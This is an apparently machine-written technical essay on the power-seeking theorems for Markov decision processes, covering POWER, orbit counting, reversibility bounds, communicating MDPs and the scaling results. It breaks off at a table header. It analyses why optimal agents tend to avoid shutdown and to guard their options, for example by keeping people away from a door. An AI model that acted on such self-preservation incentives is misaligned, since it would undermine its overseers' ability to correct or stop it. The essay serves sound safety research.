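# How the environments of real AI agents differ from the small models used in power-seeking arguments

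## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and what kind of environment do they assume?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have common "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition, unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores badly by the robot's own measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual formulation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are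 likely to pursue them.

For years, the arguments that AI agents would seek power were informal, and sceptics could reply that people making them were projecting human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) put the arguments into theorems. For a given environment, the paper considers every goal an agent might have and works out which actions are best for more of those goals. In environments with a certain structure, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are best for more goals than the alternatives. The 2021 version, on which later work builds, also drops an earlier requirement that rewards be statistically independent from one state to the next. These results and their extensions are known as the power-seeking theorems. Whether they apply to an AI agent that edits files or sends emails depends on whether its environment has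 the required structure.

### A world made of states and arrows

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for each action in each state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In a board game, a state is a position and an action is a move. A state graph shows the states as points and the actions as arrows.

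A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number for every step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. At γ = ½, a reward two steps away is worth a quarter of an immediate one. When γ is close to 1, the total depends mostly on rewards far in the future. A policy assigns one action to each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible in the environment. Loosely, the reward function is the goal, and the optimal policy is what an agent would do if it pursued that goal perfectly.

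Turner and colleagues leave the reward function unspecified and study the graph of which states lead to which. Their running example, which illustrates nearly everything in the paper, has eight states. The agent begins at a start state with three moves. One leads straight to shutdown, a terminal state, which no action can leave. Another leads left, through a door state, to two states called left 1 and left 2. The third leads right, through another door state, to right 1 and right 2. The agent cannot return to the start or cross from one side to the other.

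In the right region, the agent can stay in right 1, stay in right 2, or switch between them. The left region is similar but has one arrow missing, so the agent cannot stay in left 2 and has to move to left 1 before it can return.

To compare positions in such a graph, Turner and colleagues use visit distributions. Pick a policy and a starting state, and add up the time the agent spends in each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. The result is a list of numbers, one per state. In symbols,

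f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)],

where e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step t and 0 everywhere else. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is ½.

From shutdown there is exactly one visit distribution, with all the weight on shutdown. From left 1 there are two. At γ = ½, staying put gives 2 visits to left 1, while alternating gives 4/3 visits to left 1 and 2/3 to left 2. From right 1 there are three, since the agent can also cross to right 2 and remain there. (Alternating on the right is never strictly the best plan, because one of the two states pays at least as much as the other. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can often ignore them.)

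A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. If left 1 pays 0.3 and left 2 pays 0.9, staying in left 1 earns 0.6 and alternating earns 1.0. The set of visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), contains all the agent's options from that state, and the theorems compare these sets.

### POWER as average success

One philosophical tradition treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues make a number of this. Draw a reward function R at random from some distribution D, work out the value V* that an optimal policy would get from state s, and average over the draws. Two adjustments follow. They subtract the reward of s itself, since the agent has no control over where it already is, and they rescale the total so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is POWER:

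POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. It reads as the average reward per future step that an ideal agent could expect from s, before anyone has told it what the goal is.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward, R, at every step, so the value of shutdown is R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. Subtracting the present reward leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the rescaling factor, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves R. Since R averages ½, the POWER of shutdown is ½ at every discount rate.

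At right 1 the agent can spend all its future steps in whichever of the two right-hand states has the higher reward. After the same cancellation, the POWER of right 1 is the mean of the larger of two uniform draws. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so this mean is 2/3, again at every discount rate. The gap between ½ and 2/3 is the average value of having one more state to stay in.

Left 1 falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When left 2 has a higher reward than left 1, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. This hardly matters when γ is near 0, where the figure is close to 2/3, but at γ = 0.9 the figure is about 0.59. No state in this environment could exceed 8/9, the expected largest of eight draws. The agent could reach 8/9 only if it could get to every state in one step and stay there.

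These figures depend on drawing rewards from a uniform distribution. If the distribution instead always puts the whole reward on shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER, because an agent with that goal does best by being off. A general claim about "most goals" therefore must hold without favouring any one distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues use a counting argument. For any reward function, they assign its rewards to the states in every possible order. Eight different rewards over eight states give 40,320 arrangements. They call this family the orbit of the reward function. They say "most" reward functions favour an action if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements strictly favour it as strictly disfavour it. They write this as ≥ with the subscript "most", and apply it to distributions over reward functions in the same way.

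The proof turns each reward function that favours left into one that favours right by swapping the rewards of the two doors, of left 1 and right 1, and of left 2 and right 2. For example, if left 2 has reward 1 and every other state has 0, going left is best. After the swap, right 2 has the reward of 1, and going right is best. The swap always works because whatever the agent can do on the left, it can also do in the corresponding states on the right. No two reward functions become the same one after the swap, so left-favouring arrangements of rewards can never outnumber right-favouring ones.

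The reverse fails because the right region has an option with no counterpart on the left. If left 2 has a reward of 1 and right 2 has a reward of 0.9, a patient agent goes right, where it can get 0.9 every step instead of 1 every other step on the left. It still goes right after the two rewards are exchanged.

"Most" in these theorems means at least half, with ties counting as agreement, which is weaker than its ordinary meaning. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere makes every move optimal, so it never counts against the theorem. The count also doesn't give probabilities, which is a central complaint in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He considers an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two left-hand states at 2 and the two right-hand states at 1. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would make it go right, and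 swapping the 3 with the 2 on the state "left 1" would make it go left. Thorstad argues that the agent maximises the values it has, and that the existence of rearranged values does not show that it could easily have had them.

Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote and in their discussion that their count weighs every arrangement equally, even though some are more likely to arise than others and designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to specify an arrangement that doesn't create a bad incentive. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people train AI systems, which the theorems don't cover.

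### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 is about forks, where an agent at state s can take action a or action a′. Let F(s | a) be the set of visit distributions available to the agent if it takes a. The main condition is that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′), meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns every visit distribution in F(s | a′) into one in F(s | a). Under this condition, Turner and colleagues prove two results, each of which requires a further condition.

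If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then for most reward distributions a leads to at least as much POWER:

E[POWER after a] ≥ₘₒₛₜ E[POWER after a′].

And if the only way from s into the states behind either action is to take that action (or one with identical effects), then a is at least as likely to be optimal:

P(a is optimal at s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(a′ is optimal at s).

Both inequalities hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If a also offers an undominated option that has no match among the options a′ offers, the opposite inequalities fail. The eight-state example meets every condition when a is the action right and a′ is the action left.

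The same proposition does not apply to shutdown, even though shutdown is the smallest region in the graph. An agent that shuts down occupies one state from the next step onwards. To contain a copy of that, the right side would need a state that the agent can enter at once and never leave. It has none, because the agent has to pass through the door first. Thorstad restates the model in simplified form and uses the fork result to derive a preference for either room over shutdown at all discount rates, but this graph does not support that derivation.

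The missing step matters in practice. Suppose the eight states have the rewards −1, −10, −100, ..., −10,000,000, assigned in every possible order, and γ is ½. The single step at the right door then carries as much weight as the whole stay in the room behind it. Shutdown is better than going right in 7 of every 12 orders, because a very low reward at the door makes going right a bad option however good the rooms are. An agent that discounts this heavily therefore has no general incentive to stay on.

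The example also shows that having more POWER is different from being the best move for more goals. Turner and colleagues give a cleaner case in an appendix, where one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, for uniform rewards and γ = 1. The first move is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. Whether optimal agents seek POWER therefore depends on the structure of the graph, and is not true by definition.

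### Where patient agents end up

The shutdown argument uses the limit γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the long-run share of time it spends in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call a pattern of these shares a recurrent state distribution, and write RSD(s) for the set of patterns available from s. Six are available from the start state: always shutdown, always left 1, always right 1, always right 2, an even split between two states on the left, and an even split between two states on the right.

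Theorem 6.13 compares two collections of these patterns, D and D′. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the states involved in D and D′ play no part in any of the other undominated patterns. Then

P(some pattern in D is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(some pattern in D′ is optimal),

where "optimal" means best on average reward. Let D′ be shutdown alone and let D be the three right-hand patterns. Exchanging shutdown with right 1 supplies the copy, and the left-hand patterns use none of the same states. For most reward functions, then, ending up on the right is at least as good as ending up off. The door has stopped mattering, because the agent passes through it once and the future is endless.

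When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, direct calculation gives shutdown as the best ending for about 24 per cent of reward functions, the left region for 29 per cent and the right region for 47 per cent. Optimal agents in this small example therefore tend to avoid shutdown but do not always do so. The share favouring shutdown would fall if the graph had more places where the agent could settle.

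Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to any single state in which the agent can remain. If the agent can reach state x for certain and stay there, and can do the same with at least one other state, then for most reward functions

P(some pattern other than "always x" is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P("always x" is optimal).

The corollary restricts only where agents settle, not which states they pass through. A robot in a room can idle at the exact centre, and the corollary implies that for most reward functions it is not optimal to stay there for ever, though the robot may well pass through. Shutdown is different only because an agent that enters it can never leave. An agent that does best by settling elsewhere must therefore never enter shutdown, which is how Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off.

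They illustrate it with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final screen forever. Suppose a ghost is immediately to the player's left. Going left leads to one fixed screen, while going any other way keeps thousands of long-run patterns within reach, including many other final screens. By the corollary, most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

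The Pac-Man argument needs predictable ghosts, because the corollary requires at least two states that the agent can reach with certainty. If a ghost moves at random and its position is part of the screen, a player who survives the next step can no longer guarantee any particular final screen. No guaranteed ending on the right then matches the one on the left, so the corollary no longer applies. Most reward functions might still favour survival, but showing this would require a different proof. Turner and colleagues acknowledge more generally that irregular randomness in an environment makes the condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet.

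Thorstad's Dreamland Problem is a different kind of objection. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each one step from all the others, which the agent can enter but never leave. A large enough network contains copies of both rooms, so the counting argument now favours entering it. If the network's states stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep, the reasoning that implied most agents would resist shutdown now implies that most would count sheep forever. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. It may instead be wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same and value them alike. In that case, the number of states on each side was never a good guide to what the agent would do. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which does seem better. The proofs hold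 either way, but applying them to a real machine becomes harder to justify, since someone has to decide how many states to draw for "off".

### The conditions to check against real environments

Turner and colleagues write that their "results do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They note that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they still expect the main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture, without proof, that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense when γ is close to 1. They also say that nobody yet has a formal understanding of whether POWER-seeking policies take power away from other agents.

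The theorems, and the use people make of them, rest on seven assumptions about the environment and the agent in it:

- Forks are one-way. For the POWER half of Proposition 6.9, the agent must be unable to get back to the fork after taking the narrower branch. For the half about optimal moves, no other route may lead into either branch. Turner and colleagues judge that such forks "seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions", and they treat moves that the agent can take back in a separate proposition.

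- Regions contain copies of one another. A larger region is not enough by itself; it has to reproduce the smaller one's options exactly, probabilities included. Turner and colleagues argue that the environments researchers build are often regular enough for this. A robot that can move freely among three similar rooms, for instance, has three matching sets of long-run patterns, one for each room.

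- Shutdown is a terminal state. Nobody restarts the agent, restores it from a copy or puts a successor to work on the same goal. A single point, with a single reward, stands for every future in which the agent is off, whatever else happens in that future.

- The agent observes everything. A policy in these proofs is a choice of action for each state, so the agent must always know which state it is in. An agent that sees one web page or one folder at a time does not.

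- The set of states is finite and fixed. The agent travels for ever through a list of situations settled in advance, collecting reward as it goes. This is a choice of framework. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) approaches the same question with finite decision trees, in which only the final outcome has a value.

- No other agents appear in the model. Pac-Man's ghosts are part of the rule that turns one screen into the next. They have no goals of their own, and they cannot bargain with the player, learn its habits or change the rules in response.

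- The agent chooses optimally. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomically large number of actions, only two of which lead to certain desirable states. An optimal policy takes the right one whenever it pays, although no learner would find it in any reasonable time. Their appendix defines a version of POWER for such limited agents, and later theorems extend the counting argument to agents that are not optimal.

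## What happens to the result when actions can be undone?

In the eight-state example, the agent can't undo any of its moves. On a computer, an agent can undo much of what it does, meaning that it can return to the earlier state by its own means. For example, it can go back after opening the wrong folder, or rename a file it named incorrectly. Turner and colleagues cover such actions in Proposition 5.5, which is in tension with their result about forks. If an agent can quickly undo a move and cares about the distant future, the move hardly changes its POWER.

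### The most POWER an undoable move can cost

Suppose that all rewards lie between b and c, and that the agent can get from state s to state s′ in one step, and back again in one step, without fail. Then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

The proof relies on the fact that an agent in the state with less POWER can move to the state with more POWER, which we call s.

1. Rearranging the definition, POWER(s′, γ) is the average, over reward functions, of (1 − γ) times the highest value the agent can secure for its next step onwards.
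2. From s′ the agent can always go to s next. That may not be its best move, so POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ) E[V*(s, γ)].
3. The value of s is the reward at s plus everything that follows, and POWER measures what follows. So (1 − γ) E[V*(s, γ)] = (1 − γ) E[R(s)] + γ POWER(s, γ).
4. The reward at s is at least b, which gives POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ POWER(s, γ).
5. Therefore POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ) ≤ (1 − γ)(POWER(s, γ) − b). POWER is an average reward and can't exceed c, so the right-hand side is at most (c − b)(1 − γ).

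For longer routes, we can add the limits for each move. If d moves separate s from s′, and the agent can undo each of them in one step, the gap is at most d(c − b)(1 − γ). Repeating step 4 along the route gives a slightly tighter limit, (c − b)(1 − γᵈ), which never exceeds the full range of rewards. This tighter limit requires only a route back from the worse state to the better one, and d is the number of steps in that route. If the agent arrived in one step but needs twenty to return by another route, d is 20.

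The agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to it. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps. The bound is then d/100 of the reward range, so an agent can lose at most 1 per cent of the range from a one-step undo. At γ = ½ the horizon is two steps, and the agent might lose half the range from a one-step undo. The proposition is therefore useful only for patient agents. The argument that agents avoid shutdown also relies on patience, so both results apply to the same agents.

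### Two rooms, with and without a way back

An agent starts in a state with a door on each side. The left door leads to a room with a single state. The right door leads to the front of a two-state room, where the agent can move in either direction between front and back. The agent can also stay put in any of the four states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

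With one-way doors, the rooms have POWER 1/2 and 2/3, the same values as shutdown and right 1 in the eight-state example. The start state has more POWER than either room. As γ approaches 1, its POWER approaches 4/5, the expected value of the largest of four draws, because the agent can still choose any of the four states to settle in.

If the doors open both ways, every state's POWER approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1, so the gap between the two rooms disappears. From any state, the agent can walk to the one with the highest reward and stay there, and the few steps it takes to get there have a negligible effect over an endless future.

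At γ = 0.99, direct calculation gives the single-state room a POWER of 0.797 and the start state 0.799. The remaining difference of 0.002 is well below the limit of 0.01 from Proposition 5.5, which has to hold for every distribution of rewards.

If the agent instead needs 20 steps to return from the single-state room, along a passage where it earns nothing, the sum of one-step bounds allows a gap of 0.20, and the tighter version allows 0.18. The room's actual POWER falls to 0.70, about 0.10 below that of the start state.

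The last column below converts these figures into reward. It shows the average loss over all goals, in total discounted reward at γ = 0.99, when someone pushes the agent from the start state into the single-state room and the agent then does the best it can. An agent that received the highest possible reward at every step would collect 100.

| Way out of the single-state room | POWER of the room | Average loss from the push |
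|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 29.6 |
| 20 steps | 0.70 | 9.5 |
| 1 step | 0.80 | 0.2 |

As γ approaches 1, the loss when there is no way out grows without limit, because the agent keeps losing about 0.3 per step. The other two losses level off at about 11.6 and 0.2.

### Most goals still favour the larger room

A patient agent that begins in the start state ends up in the same place whichever way the doors open. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so half of all reward functions lead the agent to settle in the two-state room, a quarter lead it to the single-state room and a quarter keep it at the start. Theorem 6.13, the result that more goals lead agents to larger sets of long-run patterns, compares only the patterns available from the start and has no condition on whether the agent can leave them.

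Two-way doors can affect whether the theorem's condition about overlap holds. They create new round trips, such as going back and forth between the start and a room, which share states with the patterns that the theorem compares. In this example the round trips don't affect the result, because a round trip yields the average of the rewards along it, and staying in the highest-reward state on the route is at least as good. If the agent can't stay in some states, a round trip can be the best plan for some goals, and one has to check the condition again.

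The same reasoning applies to Dreamland, the network of states that Thorstad gives no exit. If the agent can stay in any state it reaches, adding an exit doesn't change the count for patient agents, and most goals still lead them to Dreamland. Thorstad's doubts about counting states therefore apply to reversible environments as much as to one-way ones.

When actions can be undone, an agent loses very little by making a wrong first move. An agent whose best state is on the right will still go right at once, since a detour slightly reduces its reward. But if it goes left by mistake, or somebody sends it left, it can turn round. This matters for the argument about power-seeking, which is largely about precautions. An agent that stands to lose 30 units of reward has reason to give up as many as 30 to prevent the push, for example by keeping people away from the door. When the loss is 0.2, nearly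 any precaution would use up more reward than it saves. The agent still has a preferred place to be, but it has hardly any reason to defend its freedom to go there, because it can still get there after being pushed left.

One condition of Proposition 6.9, the fork result, fails here. Let a be the right door and a′ the left door. The set of visit distributions through the right door still contains a copy of the set through the left door, which we get by swapping the single-state room with the front of the two-state room. But the proposition also requires that the agent be unable to return to the fork after taking a′, and here it can return.

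The proof depends on that condition because it represents the options behind a door with the set F(s | a′), which covers policies that choose a′ at s. In these proofs, a policy makes the same choice every time it reaches a given state. This doesn't matter if the door is one-way, since the agent visits the fork only once. But if the agent can come back through the door, a policy that chose left will choose left again. So when a′ is "left", F(s | a′) omits the plan "come back and go right", although the POWER of the left room includes it. We can therefore no longer determine which room has more POWER by comparing the two sets.

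The other half of Proposition 6.9, about which move is more often optimal, doesn't apply here either. It requires that the agent can reach the states behind the two doors only by going through one of them. With two-way doors, the start state lies behind both, and the agent can be there by staying put. If the agent had to go through one of the doors at the start, this half would apply even with two-way doors. So the theorem can still rank the first moves in a reversible environment, but the ranking matters much less because the agent loses so little by choosing the lower-ranked move.

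### When every state can be reached from every other

The two-room example belongs to a class that researchers in reinforcement learning have studied for decades. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the diameter of an MDP as follows. For each pair of states, find the policy that gets from the first to the second soonest on average. The diameter, D, is the longest of these average travel times:

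D = max over s, s′ of min over policies π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

The two-room example has a diameter of 3 when exits take one step, which is the distance from the single-state room to the back of the other room. The diameter is 22 with the 20-step passage and infinite with one-way doors, because some states then can't be reached from others.

An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating. Boone (2025) points out in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* that this is a much weaker requirement than ergodicity, under which the agent keeps revisiting every state whatever policy it follows. The environment in the two-room example is communicating but not ergodic, because the agent can stay in one room forever. The weaker condition is the useful one here because it requires only that the agent be able to go back.

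In a communicating MDP, the best average reward an agent can achieve over an endless future is the same from every starting state. An agent that starts somewhere bad can first travel to where the best plan begins, and a finite journey doesn't change an endless average. So all states have the same POWER at γ = 1, whatever the distribution of rewards. This POWER equals the best average reward, averaged over goals, which is 4/5 in the two-room example.

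For γ below 1, the diameter takes over the role of d. Auer and colleagues give the argument in plain form for rewards between 0 and 1. If one state were worth more than D above another, an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one in D steps on average, miss at most D units of reward on the way, and end up better off than its supposed best. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) restates a lemma that links this to discounting:

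|(1 − γ)V*(s, γ) − J*| ≤ (1 − γ)D,

where J* is the best average reward. Applying the walking argument of Proposition 5.5 to average travel times then gives, for any two states,

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ D(c − b)(1 − γ).

Differences in POWER are small whenever the horizon is much longer than the diameter. A fully reversible environment can still violate this condition if getting from one end to the other takes longer than the agent's horizon.

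An irreversible step affects a patient agent's POWER only when it puts a place to settle, or some other lasting pattern of behaviour, out of reach. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) works with weakly communicating MDPs, which consist of one set of mutually reachable states plus some states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. In these MDPs, the best average reward is the same from every state. For example, a robot that has to leave its packing crate and can't climb back in loses nothing that lasts. But if the robot could have stayed in the crate forever, leaving is a permanent loss for any goal best achieved by staying.

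### Adding one irreversible action

We can add a bolt to the single-state room in the earlier example of two rooms with doors that open both ways. If the agent slides the bolt, it enters a fifth state, the locked room, and stays there forever. The locked room's reward is drawn in the same way as the other states' rewards.

As γ approaches 1, the POWER of each of the four original states approaches 5/6, the expected largest of five draws. The locked room has POWER 1/2, so a gap of 1/3 remains even for a very patient agent. Averaged over goals, a locked-in agent loses about a third of a unit of reward per step from then on. Shutdown is similarly irreversible for as long as nobody restarts the agent.

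The gap has returned only at the bolt. The agent still loses almost nothing by entering the single-state room or making any other move among the four original states, so it has reason to be careful about the bolt and anyone who might slide it, but not about the door. Because the agent can't return to the choice after sliding the bolt, the POWER half of Proposition 6.9 applies again to the choice between sliding it and walking back to the start. Corollary 6.14 also applies again, so for most reward functions a patient agent does best by settling somewhere other than the locked room. With uniform rewards, the locked room is best for one goal in five.

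We can simplify a large environment, at least where actions are deterministic, by grouping states that the agent can move between in both directions. For a sufficiently patient agent, all the states in a group have practically the same POWER. Steps between groups are all one-way, since groups connected in both directions would be a single group. An environment with a million reversible actions and three irreversible ones therefore shrinks to a small graph with at most three one-way arrows, which is much more like the examples in the power-seeking literature than the original is. The one-way arrows in those examples are thus not unrealistic in themselves, but we still need to check where such arrows belong in a real environment and how much lies on each side of them.

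In the limit of perfect patience, an irreversible step can lower an agent's POWER or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because an agent that can reach a region for certain already has that region's options. An optimal agent may still take such a step. In the model with one-way doors, three-quarters of reward functions lead a patient agent to leave the start state, where its POWER is highest.

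All of this assumes an agent that knows its environment. A single irreversible action changes even more for an agent that has to learn. In a communicating MDP, the agent can recover from its experiments. Auer and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, starts with no knowledge of the transitions or rewards, and with high probability its average shortfall per step goes to zero over time. The bound on its total shortfall grows in proportion to the diameter, because the agent may have to find its way back after a bad experiment.

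Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why nothing similar is possible once mistakes can be permanent. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. It can't try both, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions and if knowledge carries over between similar states, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

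That result complicates the usual account of how irreversibility affects an agent's incentives. The agents in the power-seeking theorems never need advice, but an agent that doesn't know which of two doors it can't go back through may do better by keeping a knowledgeable supervisor available.

### When undoing is slow, uncertain or costly

A slow undo differs from a quick one only in how long it takes relative to the horizon. The agent lost 9.5 units to the 20-step passage when the horizon was 100 steps. With a horizon of 1,000 steps it loses about 11.4, but the possible total is ten times larger. A delay of any fixed length therefore matters little to a very patient agent.

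Uncertainty comes in two forms with very different effects. In the first, the agent can keep trying to leave the single-state room, and each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success, so it needs 20 attempts on average. The diameter is an average travel time, so the general bound applies unchanged. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible gap in POWER is 0.17, slightly smaller than the 0.18 for a fixed 20-step return, because the agent gains more from early exits than it loses from late ones.

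Now suppose the agent gets a single attempt to leave the room. The attempt takes one step, and one time in ten it fails and leaves the agent there for good. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the room is 0.9 × 4/5 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.77, so one-tenth of the original gap of 0.3 remains at every horizon. The average loss from being pushed into the room is about 3 units at a horizon of 100 and about 30 at a horizon of 1,000. The unreliable exit is better than the 20-step passage at the shorter horizon and much worse at the longer one. A patient agent should therefore be more concerned about a small risk of permanent failure than about a long delay before a certain exit. An undo that works "almost always" doesn't make an action reversible in the sense the bounds require.

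Penalties for going back divide in a similar way. If the agent loses K units of reward once each time it goes back, the room's POWER falls by at most K(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99, a 10-unit penalty lowers POWER by at most about 0.10. The effect vanishes as γ approaches 1, so this kind of penalty acts like a delay.

Undoing an action is different when it uses up something the agent can't replace. Suppose the agent has a single token that opens the door of the single-state room from the inside, once, and its rewards depend only on which room it is in. For a patient agent, the room has POWER 4/5 with the token and 1/2 without it. An agent that uses the token to leave and returns to the start is in the same place but has fewer options, so it hasn't returned to its earlier state. The state has to include the number of tokens left, which makes every use of a token irreversible. If the agent can earn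 more tokens, the environment is communicating again, with a diameter that includes the time it takes to earn them. A backup that the agent can restore only once has the same structure as the token, as does a colleague who will forgive only one mistake.

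## Does more branching mean more reason to seek power, and who decides what counts as a separate state?

An agent that has spent its only token can be back in the same room but in a different state, because the state includes the number of tokens left. For every environment, someone has to decide which differences make two situations separate states. This decision affects the power-seeking theorems as well as reversibility, because the theorems compare the options available after each action. A thousand slightly different situations give the agent one place to settle if they count as one state, and a thousand places if they count as separate states.

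### More copies, stronger tendency

Turner and colleagues proved only that at least half of the arrangements of rewards favour the larger set of options, however much larger it is. They conjectured that this majority grows with the difference in size, so that with 500 times as many options on the right, at least 500 reward functions would favour going right for every one that favours going left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general version of this conjecture.

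Their condition is that the larger set of outcomes, B, contains n separate copies of the smaller set, A. For each copy, there must be a way of swapping pairs of outcomes that turns A into that copy and leaves the other copies where they are. The swaps must also leave the agent's complete set of options unchanged. Then, in every orbit (the family of all arrangements of the same rewards),

(arrangements that strictly favour B) ≥ n × (arrangements that strictly favour A).

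At most one arrangement in n + 1 can therefore strictly favour A, so at least n/(n + 1) of them rate B at least as highly. This bound is the original half for one copy and three-quarters for three. Turner's *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (2021), an earlier and informal statement of the result, uses the three-copy example.

Suppose a patient agent cares only about which final state it reaches. It can go left, to a single final state, or right, to a hall with exits to three final states. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 orders, and 6 of these put the 4 on the left. In each of the 6, swapping the 4 with each right-hand reward in turn gives three orders in which going right is best. The 18 orders produced this way are all different, because swapping the 4 back to the left recovers the original order. So 18 of the 24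 orders favour going right.

The theorem counts only whole copies of the smaller set. If dying leads to 2 possible final states and living leads to 51, the larger set holds 25 copies of the smaller one with one state left over, and the theorem guarantees 25/26. Turner conjectured that the true figure in such cases is 51/53, the figure a direct count gives when all the rewards differ. The two figures differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

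Turner concluded in his post that survival is optimal under nearly all arrangements in the real world, where an agent can do trillions of things if it survives and very little if it doesn't. He has since changed his mind about how much this matters, and in a note added in 2023 he calls the post correct "in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because training doesn't produce agents that optimise their reward functions.

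The 2022 theorem doesn't require an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli consider a Pac-Man player with three possible endings: a ghost, an apple and a cherry. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. A player that maximises value chooses fruit in four of the six, and so does a player that minimises it. A player that picks at random among the endings worth at least 3 always chooses fruit in the two assignments where the ghost is worth 0, and is equally likely to choose fruit or the ghost in the other four. Under any rule that depends only on the expected values of the options, the assignments that make fruit more likely than the ghost are at least twice as numerous as those that make the ghost more likely. This doesn't hold for a player that heads for the ghost regardless of the values.

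If even a player that wants the worst ending usually avoids the ghost, the tendency comes from there being two fruits and one ghost, and has little to do with good planning. The tendency therefore depends on what gets counted. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible moves. Suppose that the player dies unless it climbs down. If a goal attaches rewards to the first move, at least four-fifths of the possible arrangements of rewards favour one of the other four moves. If a goal attaches rewards to what the player sees later, most arrangements favour climbing down, because it gives access to far more outcomes.

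### One environment, three kinds of goal

Turner's pixel-flipping environment shows the same effect with larger numbers. An agent sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. In one example, the image has four pixels, all white at the start, and the episode lasts 50 steps. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that nothing it does in the remaining 49 steps changes the image. After any other first move, it keeps control until the end. Nothing is random. The comparison is between flipping pixel 1 first and flipping pixel 2 first.

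If goals can assign any value to any full history of actions and images, they have no overall tendency to favour surviving over dying. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has four choices at each of 49 steps, which makes 4⁴⁹ histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹. It has exactly as many after flipping pixel 1, because the dead agent still picks a pixel at every step, and a goal of this kind can value picking pixel 3 every time over alternating between 3 and 4. Each history that begins with pixel 1 can therefore be paired with one that begins with pixel 2. Swapping the values within every pair turns a goal that favours dying into one that favours surviving, and the reverse, so the two groups of goals are the same size. Turner compares the best behaviour for a typical goal of this kind to random twitching.

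If goals depend only on the sequence of images, all 4⁴⁹ histories of the dead agent count as one, because they show the same frozen picture. The living agent's 4⁴⁹ histories remain separate, because every flip is visible. The scaling result then guarantees that flipping pixel 2 scores at least as high as dying under all but about one arrangement in 3 × 10²⁹.

The power-seeking theorems use goals over states. Suppose the state consists of the image, the step number and whether the agent is alive, and the last image stays on the screen for ever. For an agent that maximises its average reward, only that last image then matters. Each step flips exactly one pixel, so after 50 steps a living agent always has an even number of black pixels. That leaves 8 possible final images for a living agent and 1 for a dead one.

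| What a goal can depend on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Guaranteed share for pixel 2 |
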